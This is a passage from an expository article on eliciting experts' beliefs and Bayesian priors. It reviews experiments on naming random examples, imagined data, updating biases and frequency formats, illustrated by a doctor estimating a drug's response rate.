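León-Villagrá, Castillo and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting Human Beliefs using Random Generation*, collected many more examples by having people answer aloud. They recruited 60 people through Mechanical Turk and assigned each person one of six quantities: cake baking times, film lengths, film earnings, human lifespans, the lengths of pharaohs' reigns, or the points one team scores in an American football game. People imagined writing every value on a sheet of paper, shuffling the sheets in a hat and drawing them out one at a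 time. A metronome ticked every two seconds for two minutes, and people said a value at each tick, producing 59 values each on average.

The same people also gave deciles, which are the quantiles at 10%, 20% and so on, along with the lowest and highest values. They then made predictions from partial information, such as a cake's total baking time given how long it had already been in the oven. The researchers tested how well they could forecast these predictions from each set of answers. For the spoken values, they discarded any smaller than the observation and took the median of the rest. If someone had said 25, 30, 45, 50 and 60 minutes, the forecast for a cake already in the oven for 40 minutes would be 50. For the deciles, they first had to fit a curve or fill in the distribution between the stated points.

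| Measure | Spoken values | Deciles |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the real data (0 is perfect) | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Error in forecasting the person's own predictions | 1.17 | 1.53 |
| People whose predictions the method forecast better | 32 | 28 |

The distance is the largest gap between two running totals, so 0.36 means that the share of cases below some value was wrong by 36 percentage points. Neither method came close to the real data, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. Answers about lifespans were especially inaccurate, possibly because people gave the ages of the living instead of ages at death.

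The second measure scales the error by how much the person's own predictions varied. On this measure, the advantage of the spoken values was barely statistically significant (p = 0.044), and each method worked better for nearly the same number of people. Some of the deciles' error may also have come from converting them into a distribution. Pooling the spoken values of small groups helped more clearly, reducing the error from 1.17 to 0.89. *Eliciting Beliefs with Random Generation Tasks* (2024), a fuller follow-up, reports accuracy comparable to that of an established method across a wide range of quantities, which is a more modest result than outperforming deciles.

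Football teams mostly score in threes and sevens, so totals of 3, 7 and 10 are common, while 4 and 5 are rare and no professional team has ever finished with 1. Ten people named football scores, and most knew little about the sport, rating their knowledge at 1.7 out of 6 on average. Even so, how often they named each score from 0 to 10 correlated with how often it really occurs, at 0.43 on average. Those who claimed more knowledge came closer to the real pattern, although ten people are too few to say how strong that relationship is. Deciles would have smoothed over the gaps between common scores, and so would counters unless the interviewer already knew where to put narrow ranges.

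People can also name things that have no numerical scale. In *Randomly Generating Stereotypes*, Falben, Castillo and colleagues used the method to study beliefs about which people hold which jobs. The 2024 follow-up also includes non-numerical beliefs.

León-Villagrá and colleagues excluded 24 people under rules they had set in advance. Eleven of them had recorded no numbers in the speaking task. Seven, possibly including some of those 11, had given deciles in the wrong order, so both the speaking task and the direct questions led to exclusions.

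A more serious limit for the drug company is that participants named values for individual cases, such as single cakes and films. A doctor who names possible response rates for one new drug is instead guessing repeatedly at a single unknown number.

### Four answer formats and two sample sizes

Kim and colleagues did ask for guesses at a single unknown number. In their second study, 800 Mechanical Turk workers gave their beliefs about a proportion, saw a chart of survey results and then gave their beliefs again. Half of them judged the share of women in the technology industry who feel that mental health often affects their work, and saw data from 158 people. The other half judged the share of residents in assisted living who have dementia, and saw data from 750,000. The researchers randomly assigned 200 people to each of four formats:

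- typing five example proportions, with a confidence rating for each;
- giving five examples and ratings in the same way, but by clicking on a grid of icons;
- placing 100 balls in ranges five percentage points wide;
- stating the most likely proportion, m, and the probability that the truth lay between 0.75m and 1.25m.

The researchers fitted a beta distribution to each person's first answers, added the survey's counts to its parameters a and b as Bayes' theorem requires, and compared the result with the person's second answers. The format had no consistent effect on how well the two matched. People who placed balls were slightly more consistent with one another. But after seeing the data, more than half of them arranged the balls in a nearly symmetrical hump across more than three ranges, perhaps because they thought a distribution should look like that.

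This result counts against the idea that people reason much better about evidence simply because they can answer in examples. It doesn't show that the formats record beliefs equally well, because the researchers had no independent measure of what people believed. A format that distorted the first and second answers in the same way could still pass the test.

People almost ignored the size of the survey, and this mattered far more than the format. Kim and colleagues calculated how many observations each person had treated the survey as containing, by subtracting a + b before the data from a + b afterwards. The median was 41 for the survey of 158 people and 52 for the survey of 750,000. The means were 212 and 360. The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the study with the sizes swapped between the two topics, so the topics did not cause it.

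The formats explain a little of this. If the proportion was around 30%, even someone who put all 100 balls into one range would look no more certain than a person who had seen about a thousand cases, so nobody could have expressed the certainty that 750,000 cases justify. But that limit is still about 20 times the median of 52. The same neglect of sample size would affect a prior that an interviewer infers from someone's reaction to imagined data.

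### Judging from a few mental samples

One family of theories holds that people judge a probability by bringing a few cases to mind and reporting roughly the share in which the event happens. If so, direct questions and requests for examples are less different than they look. The doctor would use a hypothetical sample even to answer a direct question, but the interviewer wouldn't see it.

Early evidence came from Edward Vul and Harold Pashler, who in 2008 asked people the same factual questions twice. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess, especially if three weeks had passed between them. If people used everything they knew for each guess, a second one would add nothing. Four experiments in *Naïve Point Estimation* (Lindskog, Winman and Juslin, 2013) supported the idea that people estimate quantities by retrieving a small sample at the moment of judgement,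 limited by short-term memory, rather than by consulting a summary they have already worked out. Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater argued in 2016 that a brain could approximate Bayesian reasoning by sampling in this way, without calculating probabilities.

Jian-Qiao Zhu, Sanborn and Chater turned the idea into a formula in 2020, in a model they call the Bayesian sampler. A person imagines N cases, and the event happens in S of them. Because a small sample can mislead, the person does not report S/N but

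(S + β) / (N + 2β),

where β is a positive number. This is the mean of the distribution that someone would reach by starting from Beta(β, β) and then seeing the N cases. With β = 1, a doctor who imagines five patients and pictures none of them responding would answer 1/7, or 14%, instead of zero. If she pictures four responding, she would answer 5/7, or 71%, instead of 80%.

The model predicts that stated probabilities will vary from one occasion to the next and lean towards one half, though less when the person imagines more cases. Named examples should also vary, but the person reports the imagined cases directly, so there is no estimate to adjust towards one half. A long list of examples should therefore reflect the belief more accurately than one stated probability.

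In Kim and colleagues' first study, only 2 of 50 people ended up within one percentage point of the most likely value that Bayes' theorem implied for them, yet the average of everybody's distributions was close to the Bayesian answer. This fits the idea that each person relies on a few samples, since their individual errors should then largely cancel out. But any errors that differ from person to person would also tend to cancel out, so the finding doesn't distinguish sampling from other explanations.

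Li, Falbén and colleagues (2024), in *Probability, but not utility, influences repeated mental simulations of risky events*, asked the same people for imagined samples and for probabilities. In one experiment, 36 people imagined shaking a box of ten coins and said how many landed heads, about 148 times in four minutes. They then gave the probability of each number of heads. The two sets of answers were similar, and both put too little weight on the middle numbers and too much on the extremes. If people had adjusted only the probabilities they gave, the imagined numbers should have been closer to the truth.

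There are other possible explanations for the match. People always gave the probabilities after saying the values aloud, so they may have based them on what they had just said. Or they may have had mistaken beliefs about coins, which both formats measured accurately.

### How named examples mislead

In *Generated outcomes in risky choice reveal biased sampling and sequential dependencies*, Spicer, Li and colleagues (2026) ruled out the second explanation by keeping the correct probabilities on the screen. In two experiments, about 100 people looked at pairs of gambles and spent two minutes per pair typing outcomes as if they were playing the gambles repeatedly. They still named rare outcomes too often and common ones too seldom. According to the researchers' fitted line for the first experiment, an outcome with a 1% chance made up about 7% of the answers, and one with an 80% chance about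 70%. The amount of money at stake had no detectable effect.

The first outcome that people typed for each gamble followed the stated probabilities closely, without this flattening. The flattening may arise partly because people avoid repeating themselves. In the first experiment, they gave the same outcome twice in a row 57% of the time, compared with the 63% expected from independent draws. Someone who keeps switching away from a common outcome will name the rare ones too often.

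Successive examples also resemble each other. In *Explaining the flaws in human random generation as local sampling with momentum*, Castillo, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2024) asked 20 people to name the heights of British men or women at random. Each height differed from the last by about 10 cm on average, compared with about 18 cm when the researchers shuffled the same heights into a random order. People also tended to keep going up or down for several heights in a row. Castillo and colleagues explain this as local sampling, in which people find each new example by moving a short way from the one before.

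An analyst who treats such examples as independent will overestimate how much they reveal. In *People Need About Five Seconds to be Random*, Castillo, Leon Villagra and colleagues estimate that a person needs about five seconds to produce one random sample, although the time varied widely between people. At that rate, 60 values spoken in two minutes amount to about 24 independent ones, and five response rates that a doctor lists in ten seconds amount to about two.

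The two habits have opposite effects on the result. A short list is likely to be too narrow, because its values stay close to the doctor's starting point. A long list covers a wider range, but its values may be too evenly spread. For *Examining the relationship between environmental distributions and belief*, Leon Villagra, Castillo and colleagues collected long lists from 120 people for eight everyday quantities. For six of the eight, the named values had higher entropy than the real data, meaning they were less predictable and more evenly spread. The researchers suggest that broad beliefs may be useful in a changing world, but reluctance to repeat a value would produce the same pattern even if people's beliefs were not broad.

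Short lists also miss the tails. Even if the doctor's five examples were independent, the chance that all of them lay inside her own 90% interval would be 59% (0.9⁵). With 24 independent examples, that chance falls to 8%, but she would still have a 79% chance of leaving out a possibility she considers 1% likely. In the gambling experiments, people readily named rare outcomes, but they could read a list of every outcome.

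The first example a person thinks of depends on what stands out. An article in Nautilus describes an experiment in which people imagined having time to show just one zoo animal to children who were frightened of large animals. Large, striking and dangerous animals still came to mind first, and people then settled on a suitable one. A doctor might likewise think first of the drug that cured a memorable patient.

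The wording of the request may help with this. In *The Development of the “First Thing That Comes to Mind”*, adults learned whether a fictional tool worked better when it was longer or shorter. The first length that came to mind was skewed towards lengths that worked better, but their predictions about a randomly chosen tool were not. *Random Generation is What Comes to Mind* found almost no difference between asking for what comes to mind and asking for random items, but it compared how sequences departed from randomness, such as by staying close to the previous item, and its task had no ideal value that could bias answers in one direction. When an expert has a stake in the answer, such as a doctor who hopes a drug will work, it is safer to ask for a random draw.

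Asking for examples may even change what people think. In their second experiment, Spicer and colleagues had people choose between the gambles both before and after naming outcomes. The share who preferred a gamble with a 1% chance of £101 and a 99% chance of £1 to a certain £2 rose from 52% to 70%. Preferences moved towards the riskier gamble in nearly every pair, as one would expect if naming outcomes had led people to give rare wins more weight. The evidence is only suggestive, because the experiment had no group that chose twice without naming outcomes. However, the researchers found no such shift in an older data set with repeated choices between the same gambles.

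### Choosing between two examples

An interviewer can avoid some of these problems by supplying the examples himself and asking the doctor only to choose between them. Sanborn, Thomas Griffiths and Richard Shiffrin developed this method, known as Markov chain Monte Carlo with people, in work published in 2010. It borrows from a family of computer algorithms that draw samples from a distribution by taking small random steps and settling more often on probable values. In the human version, the person's choices decide whether to take each step:

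1. The computer shows the doctor a current value, such as 30%, and a new one that it has made by adding a random amount, such as 45%.
2. She picks the one that she thinks is more likely to be near the true response rate.
3. Her choice becomes the current value, and the computer proposes another.
4. After many rounds, the analyst discards the early values, which depend on the starting point, and treats the rest as a sample of her beliefs.

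The method works if she chooses a value x over a value y with probability p(x)/(p(x) + p(y)), where p(x) is the weight she gives to x, and if the computer is as likely to propose y from x as x from y. For example, if she finds 30% twice as likely as 45%, she must pick it two times out of three. Suppose that the current values already follow her beliefs. Moves from x to y then happen at a rate proportional to p(x) × p(y)/(p(x) + p(y)). Swapping x and y leaves this expression unchanged, so moves in the two directions balance and the values continue to follow her beliefs.

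The computer proposes the values, so a case doesn't come up more often just because it is vivid, and the doctor considers rare values even if she would never have thought of them. She also doesn't need to express anything as a number. In some of the original experiments, people chose which of two stick figures looked more like a particular animal, such as a giraffe, and their choices gradually revealed what they thought giraffes looked like.

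However, each value is a short step from the last, so successive values resemble each other and the analyst needs a great many choices. The assumption that choices vary is also doubtful for a question like the doctor's. If she thinks 30% is more likely than 45%, she may choose it every time. The chain would then move to the value she thinks most likely and stay there, making her look far more certain than she is. León-Villagrá and colleagues leave a comparison of this method with random generation to future work.

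## Using imagined data to state a prior

The analyst learns very little from a choice between two values, so he needs many such choices. He can learn more from each answer by asking the doctor about groups of imagined patients. She can describe her knowledge as if it were a set of past cases, say how an imagined trial result would change her estimate, or predict what will happen to a future group. The analyst can derive a beta distribution for the response rate from any of these answers.

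### Describing knowledge as a sample

The quickest way is to ask her directly for an equivalent prior sample, meaning a number of imagined patients and how many of them responded. If she says her knowledge is equivalent to seeing 6 responders in 20 patients, the analyst uses Beta(6, 14) as the prior. This distribution has a mean of 30% and puts 95% of her belief between about 13% and 51%. If she had said 60 in 200, the mean would be the same, but the range would narrow to about 24% to 37%.

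The size of the imagined sample also determines how much the doctor's opinion counts once real data arrive. *Prior sample size extensions for assessing prior* (2014) explains that a prior worth M observations contributes M/(M + n) of the information when the real data contain n observations. If she imagines 20 patients and the trial has 80, her opinion supplies a fifth of the information behind the final estimate. If she imagines 200, her opinion would count 2.5 times as much as the trial.

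The analyst has to choose a baseline to which the imagined patients are added. The same paper treats the prior as the result of an earlier study by someone who began with a "non-informative" baseline. Beta(6, 14) assumes a baseline that adds nothing to the counts. Starting from the flat Beta(1, 1), 6 responders in 20 would give Beta(7, 15), with a mean of 32%. The difference is small here, but it matters if the doctor says her knowledge is worth two patients, neither of whom responded. If the baseline adds nothing, her counts give Beta(0, 2), which is not a usable distribution, whereas the flat baseline gives Beta(1, 3), with a mean of 25%.

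It is also unclear how she should arrive at the number. She may have treated 200 people with similar drugs. Because none of them took this one, each should count as only a fraction of a patient, but she can't work out that fraction from her experience.

### Inferring knowledge from a change of mind

She may find it easier to say what she would conclude from a particular result. In the imagined-data method, which Winkler called the hypothetical future sample, the interviewer asks for her best estimate of the response rate, m₀. He then asks her to imagine that s out of k new patients responded, and to give her new estimate, m₁. If her prior is a beta distribution worth N patients and she follows Bayes' theorem, the new estimate pools those N patients with the k imagined ones:

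m₁ = (N m₀ + s) / (N + k)

The interviewer knows everything in this equation except N, so he rearranges it:

N = (s − k m₁) / (m₁ − m₀)

Suppose the doctor starts at 0.30 and imagines 6 responders in 10. If she moves to 0.40, then N = (6 − 4)/0.10 = 20, and her prior is Beta(6, 14) again. If she moves only to 0.35, then N = (6 − 3.5)/0.05 = 50, and her prior is Beta(15, 35).

| New estimate after 6 responders in 10 | Implied size of prior sample, N | Standard deviation of the prior |
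|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 140 | 0.04 |
| 0.35 | 50 | 0.06 |
| 0.40 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 0.45 | 10 | 0.14 |
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.19 |
| 0.60 | 0 | no usable prior |

A smaller change in the estimate implies more knowledge because a well-informed person has less to learn from ten patients. But a timid person also makes a small change, so the formula overstates her knowledge. Rounding can matter too. A doctor who would say 0.38 if pressed might round to 0.35 or 0.40, which would imply a sample of 50 patients or 20.

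The formula fails for some answers. If the doctor says that ten patients are too few to change her mind, N is infinite, implying that no amount of real data could change it. Elfadaly and Garthwaite, in *Eliciting a Prior Distribution for the Error Variance in Normal Linear Models*, report that experts occasionally say a single imagined observation would not change their minds. If the doctor's new estimate is above 0.60 or below 0.30, N is negative, and no beta prior could have led to her answer.

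The interviewer also has to choose the imagined result carefully. If he picks 3 responders in 10, which matches the expert's estimate, she has no reason to change it and he learns nothing. Paul Garthwaite and James Dickey recommended in 1988 that imagined data differ enough from the expert's beliefs to change them measurably, but not so much that she dismisses the data as false.

The statistician I. J. Good had earlier used invented results to draw out beliefs, and called this the device of imaginary results. It can elicit probabilities that people would struggle to state directly. For example, a sceptic may think telepathy very unlikely but be unable to put a number on it. If there are five kinds of card, the chance of guessing ten in a row by luck is 1 in 5¹⁰, or about 1 in 9.8 million. Suppose the sceptic says that ten correct guesses would bring her to even odds. If a real telepath would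 never miss, her prior odds against telepathy must be about 9.8 million to one. Had she said nine guesses, they would be about 2 million to one, so the method gives only a rough estimate of her prior.

### Cautious and hasty updating

All of this assumes that people revise their estimates as Bayes' theorem requires. In the 1960s, the psychologist Ward Edwards and others tested this with bags of poker chips. One bag held 70% red chips and 30% blue, and another held the reverse. The experimenter picked a bag at random and drew 12 chips, returning each one before drawing the next. If 8 were red and 4 blue, the probability that they came from the mostly red bag was 0.97, but people typically said 0.7 or 0.8. Edwards called this conservatism and estimated that people needed two to five observations to change their opinions as much as one should have.

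Conservatism of this kind leads the analyst to overstate N. If the doctor gives k imagined patients only the weight of k* patients, the overstatement is by a factor of k/k*. By Edwards's estimate, knowledge equivalent to 20 patients would look like knowledge equivalent to between 40 and 100. A doctor with a Beta(6, 14) prior would move to 0.35 if she treated ten patients as four, and the analyst would then infer an N of 50, which is within this range.

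The formula overstates a person's knowledge more when the imagined sample is large, because people pay so little attention to sample size. Suppose a doctor's knowledge is worth 20 patients, and she discounts imagined surveys as heavily as the typical person in Kim and colleagues' study. The formula would put her knowledge at 77 patients after an imagined survey of 158 people, and at nearly 290,000 after one of 750,000.

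People can also err in the opposite direction. In 1973 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky told some people that a group contained 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told others that it contained 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everybody then read short descriptions of members of the group. The two sets of people gave nearly the same probabilities that a person was an engineer. Giving too little weight to the make-up of the group is called base-rate neglect. A doctor who neglected her own starting estimate this way would jump from 0.30 almost to 0.60, and the formula would imply that she had known next to nothing.

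In 1992, Dale Griffin and Tversky proposed that both errors arise because people respond too much to how striking the evidence is and too little to how much of it there is. A doctor would overreact if she imagined four responders out of four, and underreact if she imagined 60 out of 100. On this account, the analyst cannot correct her answers with a fixed allowance for conservatism, because both the size and the direction of the error depend on the result he asks her to imagine.

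He can at least look for the problem by varying the sample size. If the doctor moves from 0.30 to 0.40 after 6 responders in 10, she should move from 0.30 to 0.55 after 60 in 100. If she says 0.45 instead, her answer for the larger sample implies an N of 100, and her answer for the smaller one implies an N of 20. The discrepancy shows that something is wrong, but not which value of N, if either, describes what she knows.

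Caution can be reasonable. The doctor may suspect that patients in a small trial are younger and healthier than most, in which case ten of them should count for less than ten typical patients. Her answer then reflects her doubts about the trial as well as her knowledge of the drug. To separate the two, the interviewer should tell her that the imagined patients are drawn at random from the same population as the patients she is judging.

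### Predicting a range for future counts

The predictive method obtains a prior without imagined evidence. The interviewer asks the doctor how many of the next 100 patients will respond, and then for a range that she thinks is 90% likely to contain the number. Her best guess gives the mean of the prior, and the width of her range shows how strong the prior is.

Beta(5, 5) and Beta(50, 50) both predict 50 responders in 100, but the standard deviations of the prediction are about 16 and 7. A doctor with the Beta(5, 5) prior should therefore give a range of about 24 to 76, and a doctor with the Beta(50, 50) prior a range of about 38 to 62. For a prior with mean m that is worth N patients, the variance of the number of responders among the next n patients is

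V = n m(1 − m) × (N + n) / (N + 1).

The part before the multiplication sign is what the variance would be from chance alone, if the doctor knew the rate exactly. If R is V divided by that part, then N = (n − R)/(R − 1). For Beta(5, 5), V is 250 and the part due to chance alone is 25, so R is 10 and N is (100 − 10)/(10 − 1) = 10.

The number of future patients affects how well this works:

| Belief about the share who respond | Standard deviation in the next 10 | In the next 100 | In the next 1,000 |
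|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(5, 5) | 2.1 | 16 | 152 |
| Beta(50, 50) | 1.7 | 7 | 52 |
| Exactly one half | 1.6 | 5 | 16 |

With ten patients, chance far outweighs the doctor's uncertainty about the rate, so the three beliefs lead to almost the same prediction. With 1,000 patients, the predictions are easy to tell apart, but chance contributes so little to those from the first two beliefs that she is in effect answering a direct question about the quantiles of the rate, in different units.

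The answer also depends on how well she judges ranges, and people usually state ranges that are too narrow. If a doctor with a Beta(5, 5) prior gave a range half as wide as she should, the analyst would conclude that her knowledge was equivalent to data from 65 patients instead of 10. If she said "45 to 55", no beta prior would fit, because the number of responders would vary more than that even if she knew that the rate was exactly one half. She would probably have described her uncertainty about the rate and forgotten the chance variation among patients. The interviewer could point this out and ask again.

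A picture may help an expert remember the variation in the data. Falconer and colleagues describe a tool by Casement and Kahle that first trains the expert. She enters an expected number of successes out of 100 and sees plots of the successes and failures that this would produce. The tool then shows her sample histograms, she picks the ones that look like the data she would expect, and the tool forms the prior from her selection. She never states a range, but Falconer and colleagues think she still needs some understanding of statistics to produce a prior that matches her beliefs.

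### Comparing the techniques

Winkler (1967) asked university students for their priors about unknown proportions, using four techniques for each: stating cumulative probabilities, describing the density curve, naming an equivalent prior sample, and reacting to hypothetical future samples. The two techniques that used samples tended to give tighter priors than the other two. Winkler concluded that questioning people about their priors is generally feasible, but that success depends on the technique and the person.

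Conservatism could explain the difference, since people who revise their probabilities too little after an imagined result appear to know more than they do. The difference would also arise if people named equivalent samples that were too large. But a tight prior is not in itself an error, so the comparison does not show which technique was best.

In an experiment published in 1973, Schaefer and Borcherding used questions with known answers, such as what proportion of a group of students had a certain preference, so they could check the accuracy of the judgements. In each of four sessions, 22 students judged 18 proportions, and they received extensive feedback after every session. For each proportion, the students stated quantiles and also described an equivalent sample by giving its size and the number of successes.

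| | Ideal | Quantiles, first session | Quantiles, last session | Imagined sample, first session | Imagined sample, last session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value fell within the middle 50% of the prior | 50% | 23% | 38% | 16% | 48% |
| True value fell outside the middle 98% | 2% | 39% | 12% | 50% | 6% |

In the first session, half of the true values fell in ranges to which the priors from students' imagined samples gave almost no probability. These priors were far too narrow, even more so than those from quantiles. The students struggled greatly with the method, although their instructions had included examples of beta distributions. By the last session, their imagined samples gave better calibrated priors than their quantiles did.

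This is the best evidence for equivalent samples, but it depends on training that a real interviewer can rarely provide. The students practised on dozens of similar proportions with known answers, and they may mainly have learned to name smaller samples. A doctor judging one new drug gets no such feedback, so her answers are more likely to resemble the students' first attempts.

In *A Comparison of Two Elicitation Methods for a Prior Distribution for a Binomial Parameter*, Gavasakar (1988) proposed a method that used Good's imaginary results to find the two parameters of a beta prior, and compared it with a method by Kathryn Chaloner and George Duncan. In Chaloner and Duncan's method, as Hahn describes it in *Re-examining informative prior elicitation through the lens of MCMC*, the expert names the most likely value and then judges how likely other values are by comparison. Gavasakar simulated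 experts whose answers contained errors, and Chaloner and Duncan's method appeared more sensitive than hers.

Comparisons with the most likely value can be fragile because quite different priors may give almost the same answer. Suppose an interviewer asks how likely 7 responders in the next 20 patients are, compared with 6. A doctor with a Beta(6, 14) prior, equivalent to data on 20 patients, should say 0.89 times as likely. A doctor with a Beta(15, 35) prior, equivalent to data on 50, should say 0.88. Nobody can judge such a ratio to the second decimal place. Values further apart are more informative. For 10 responders compared with 6, the correct answers are 0.37 and 0.26.

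A simulation can show how much an error of a given size changes a formula's result, but its authors have to assume what errors people make. Suppose the correct answer in the imagined-data method is 0.40. Random slips of one percentage point either way would put N between about 17 and 23, and the average of several answers would come close to the true 20. If the doctor is conservative and always says 0.35, N is 50 every time, and averaging does not help. The two methods may also lead to errors of different sizes, because imagining a trial result and comparing two likelihoods are different mental tasks, and only experiments with people can measure those errors.

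### Models with several unknowns

Imagined data become more useful as a model's parameters become harder to discuss with experts. A regression model might predict a patient's lung reading from her age, weight and dose, with a coefficient for each. The analyst needs a prior for every coefficient and for the variance of the readings around the prediction. A doctor may have no opinion about a coefficient, even if she can easily say what reading she would expect from a 60-year-old on a low dose.

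In 1980 Joseph Kadane, Winkler and colleagues published a method that uses such predictions. The expert gives medians and other quantiles for the outcomes of cases with stated characteristics, and a computer uses these answers to calculate a prior for the coefficients and the variance. She also revises some of her answers after seeing imagined data. These data build up during the interview, because Kadane and colleagues thought that asking her to forget a result she had just taken into account would be too great a psychological burden.

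The method has a demanding step. To assess the variance, the expert has to name values that she thinks have only a 1 in 16 chance of being exceeded, and people judge such extreme quantiles badly. Elfadaly and Garthwaite replace that step with medians, building on Garthwaite and Dickey's work. For the lung readings, their procedure would go like this:

1. The doctor imagines two patients with identical characteristics and gives her median for the difference between their readings, ignoring which is higher. Suppose that she says 3 units.
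2. The computer asks her to suppose that the difference turned out to be half as large, 1.5 units. She gives a new median for another pair of patients.
3. The computer repeats this with 2, 4, 8 and 16 imagined differences. Each set includes all the earlier ones.
4. It calculates from each answer how many observed pairs her original judgement was worth, and shows her the five estimates.
5. She can revise any answer that looks out of line. The computer then takes the geometric mean of the estimates.

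Differences between matched patients work well because everything the model explains cancels out, leaving only the random variation. Larger sets matter because one pair of patients provides so little information. A single difference of 1.5 should lower the doctor's median from 3 to about 2.7 if her judgement is worth 5 pairs, and to about 2.9 if it is worth 20. After a typical set of 16 imagined differences, the two medians should be about 1.9 and 2.4, which are easier for her to tell apart.

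The program accepts only answers that imply between 1 and 50 pairs. This prevents impossible results but also hides them from the analyst. A doctor who does not want to move at all must still click inside the permitted interval, and her answer then looks like a considered judgement. Hahn objects to such restrictions in general because they treat the earlier answers as correct. If the doctor's original answer of 3 units was the mistake, her later answer still has to be consistent with it.

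Computers can now fit priors to predictions in models that have no convenient formulas. The computer simulates data from a prior, compares them with the expert's predictions and adjusts the prior until the gap is as small as possible. Marcelo Hartmann and colleagues published a general version in 2020, in which the expert gives probabilities for ranges of observable outcomes and the method allows for inconsistency in her answers instead of treating them as exact. Florence Bockting and colleagues developed a version that learns from simulations and can use several kinds of answer together, such as quantiles and averages.

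Software by Thomas and colleagues, which Falconer and colleagues also describe, shows the expert plots of simulated data instead of asking for numbers. She says whether a plot could be real, or compares two plots. After many answers, the software uses a statistical model to estimate which parameter values produce data she finds believable.

A good fit does not guarantee that the computer has found the doctor's prior, because different priors can lead to the same predictions. Suppose she predicts one patient's lung reading with a standard deviation of 10 units. Patients might vary around their average with a standard deviation of 6 while her uncertainty about that average has a standard deviation of 8, or the two figures might be swapped. Both combinations give 10, since 6² + 8² = 10². Asking her to predict the average of 1,000 patients would distinguish them, because the variation among patients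 nearly disappears in an average that large. Asking how she would change her prediction after seeing imagined data would also distinguish them, since she should change it more if she is less sure of the average.

These methods are still rarely used. Mikkola and colleagues attribute this partly to most of the methods working only for particular models, and partly to software that does not connect with the programs analysts use to build their models. They also point to a shortage of convincing success stories.

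### Sixteen imagined results for one trial

Kadane and colleagues used imagined data to determine part of a prior. In *Priors from Envisioned Posterior Judgments*, Ouyang, Eng and colleagues (2024) inferred a whole prior from people's best guesses after a series of imagined results, without asking for any range or probability. They reasoned that people are comfortable giving a best guess but uneasy about saying how uncertain it is.

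A test of the method used a Canadian trial of an exercise programme for people recovering from a stroke. The trial measured how far patients could walk in six minutes, and hospitals switched to the programme at different times. To separate the programme's effect from any general trend, the analysts wanted a prior for how much the average distance under usual care had changed from 2021 to 2022. Ten clinicians, two physicians and eight physical therapists, answered before seeing any results.

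Each clinician gave a best estimate of the change in 16 situations. In one, they had no data. In the others, they imagined that a sample of 10, 30 or 100 patients had shown a change of −30, −10, 0, +10 or +30 metres. The researchers assumed a bell-shaped prior, for which Bayes' theorem makes each estimate a weighted average of the prior mean and the imagined result. They searched for the prior mean and standard deviation that best fit each clinician's 16 answers, and used the typical gap between those answers and the best-fitting ones as a measure of incoherence.

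The clinicians' first answers varied widely, with prior means from −31 to +4 metres and standard deviations from 0.2 to 119 metres. Only three clinicians had a typical gap below 3 metres, and one, who seems to have misunderstood the task, had a gap of 22 metres. The researchers sent everyone written feedback explaining that an estimate should lie between the clinician's starting value and the imagined result, and should move closer to the result as the sample grows. Seven clinicians revised their answers. Of the five who had started with gaps of 6 metres or more, four reduced them to below 4 metres.

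Ouyang and colleagues describe most of the revised priors as only modestly different, but one clinician's standard deviation fell from 15.2 to 7.4 metres. Halving the standard deviation gives a prior the weight of about four times as many patients. The improvement in coherence is also less impressive than it seems, because the feedback had told the clinicians what coherent answers would look like. Some felt pressure to change their answers.

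Ouyang and colleagues accept that coherence is necessary for a credible prior but not sufficient. The most coherent clinician's first prior had a mean of −0.3 metres and a standard deviation of 0.2. The revised prior was perfectly coherent, but its standard deviation was zero. Taken literally, this clinician was certain that nothing had changed, and no data could have altered that belief. Ouyang and colleagues question whether such certainty could be justified.

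The check would not detect consistent conservatism. If a clinician gives every imagined patient half the proper weight, the answers still fit Bayes' theorem perfectly, but they imply a prior equivalent to twice as many patients as it should be. Asking about 16 results instead of one therefore reduces the effect of random errors and reveals when people ignore sample size, but it cannot remove the effect of consistently updating too little.

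Ouyang and colleagues did not compare their method with direct questions. They point out that their measure of incoherence could not provide a fair comparison, because their method chooses the prior that minimizes it. A prior from any other method would therefore score worse.

Imagined results may be more useful for checking a prior that came from another format. The drug company's doctor placed her counters in a pattern that fitted Beta(3.5, 8.5), which carries as much weight as data from 12 patients. If she then imagined 6 responders in 10, her estimate should rise from 29% to 43%. If she says 35% instead, either the counters made her look too uncertain or she is updating too cautiously. The interviewer cannot tell which from her answer, but he can show her both estimates and ask which she prefers.

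## Asking "how many out of 100" in place of "how probable"

The simplest hypothetical sample is a round number of cases. The interviewer asks the doctor how many times out of 100 something would happen, instead of how probable it is, and divides her answer by 100. In 1991 the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that questions about frequencies could make several well-known errors of judgement disappear, including overconfidence. Later experiments supported only part of this claim, partly because a question about counts often changes what the person is judging as well as how she answers.

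Suppose that the doctor takes a quiz of 50 questions, each with two possible answers. A researcher could ask her any of these:

- How probable is it that the answer you just gave is right?
- How many of your 50 answers are right?
- Out of 100 questions on which you felt this sure, how many would you get right?

Someone taking a 50-question quiz might have an average confidence of 80% in her answers, get 30 right, and guess that she got 31 right. Her confidence would be 20 percentage points too high, but her estimated score would be only one question too high. She may have based her confidence in each answer on what she knew of the subject, and her estimated score on remembering that she usually gets about 60% on similar quizzes. Her good estimate of the score therefore doesn't show that asking about each answer in counts would have made her less overconfident about it.

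### Confidence in answers and estimated scores

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, gave 80 students at the University of Konstanz 350 questions with two possible answers each. Fifty were general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first. In the other 300, students chose which of two West German cities had more inhabitants. The researchers drew 25 cities at random from the 65 with more than 100,000 inhabitants and used every possible pair. After each answer, the students marked their confidence on a scale from 50%, for a guess, to 100%. After every 50 questions, they estimated how many of those 50 they had got right.

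A second experiment, with 97 new students, used the same general-knowledge questions and 210 city pairs. Some students estimated their score after every 50 questions, and others after every 10, 5 or 2. For the second experiment, the table gives the results of the students who estimated after every 50.

| | General knowledge, first experiment | City pairs, first experiment | General knowledge, second experiment | City pairs, second experiment |
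|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers right | 53% | 72% | 57% | 75% |
| Average confidence | 67% | 71% | 71% | 79% |
| Estimated score | 51% | 53% | 52% | 64% |

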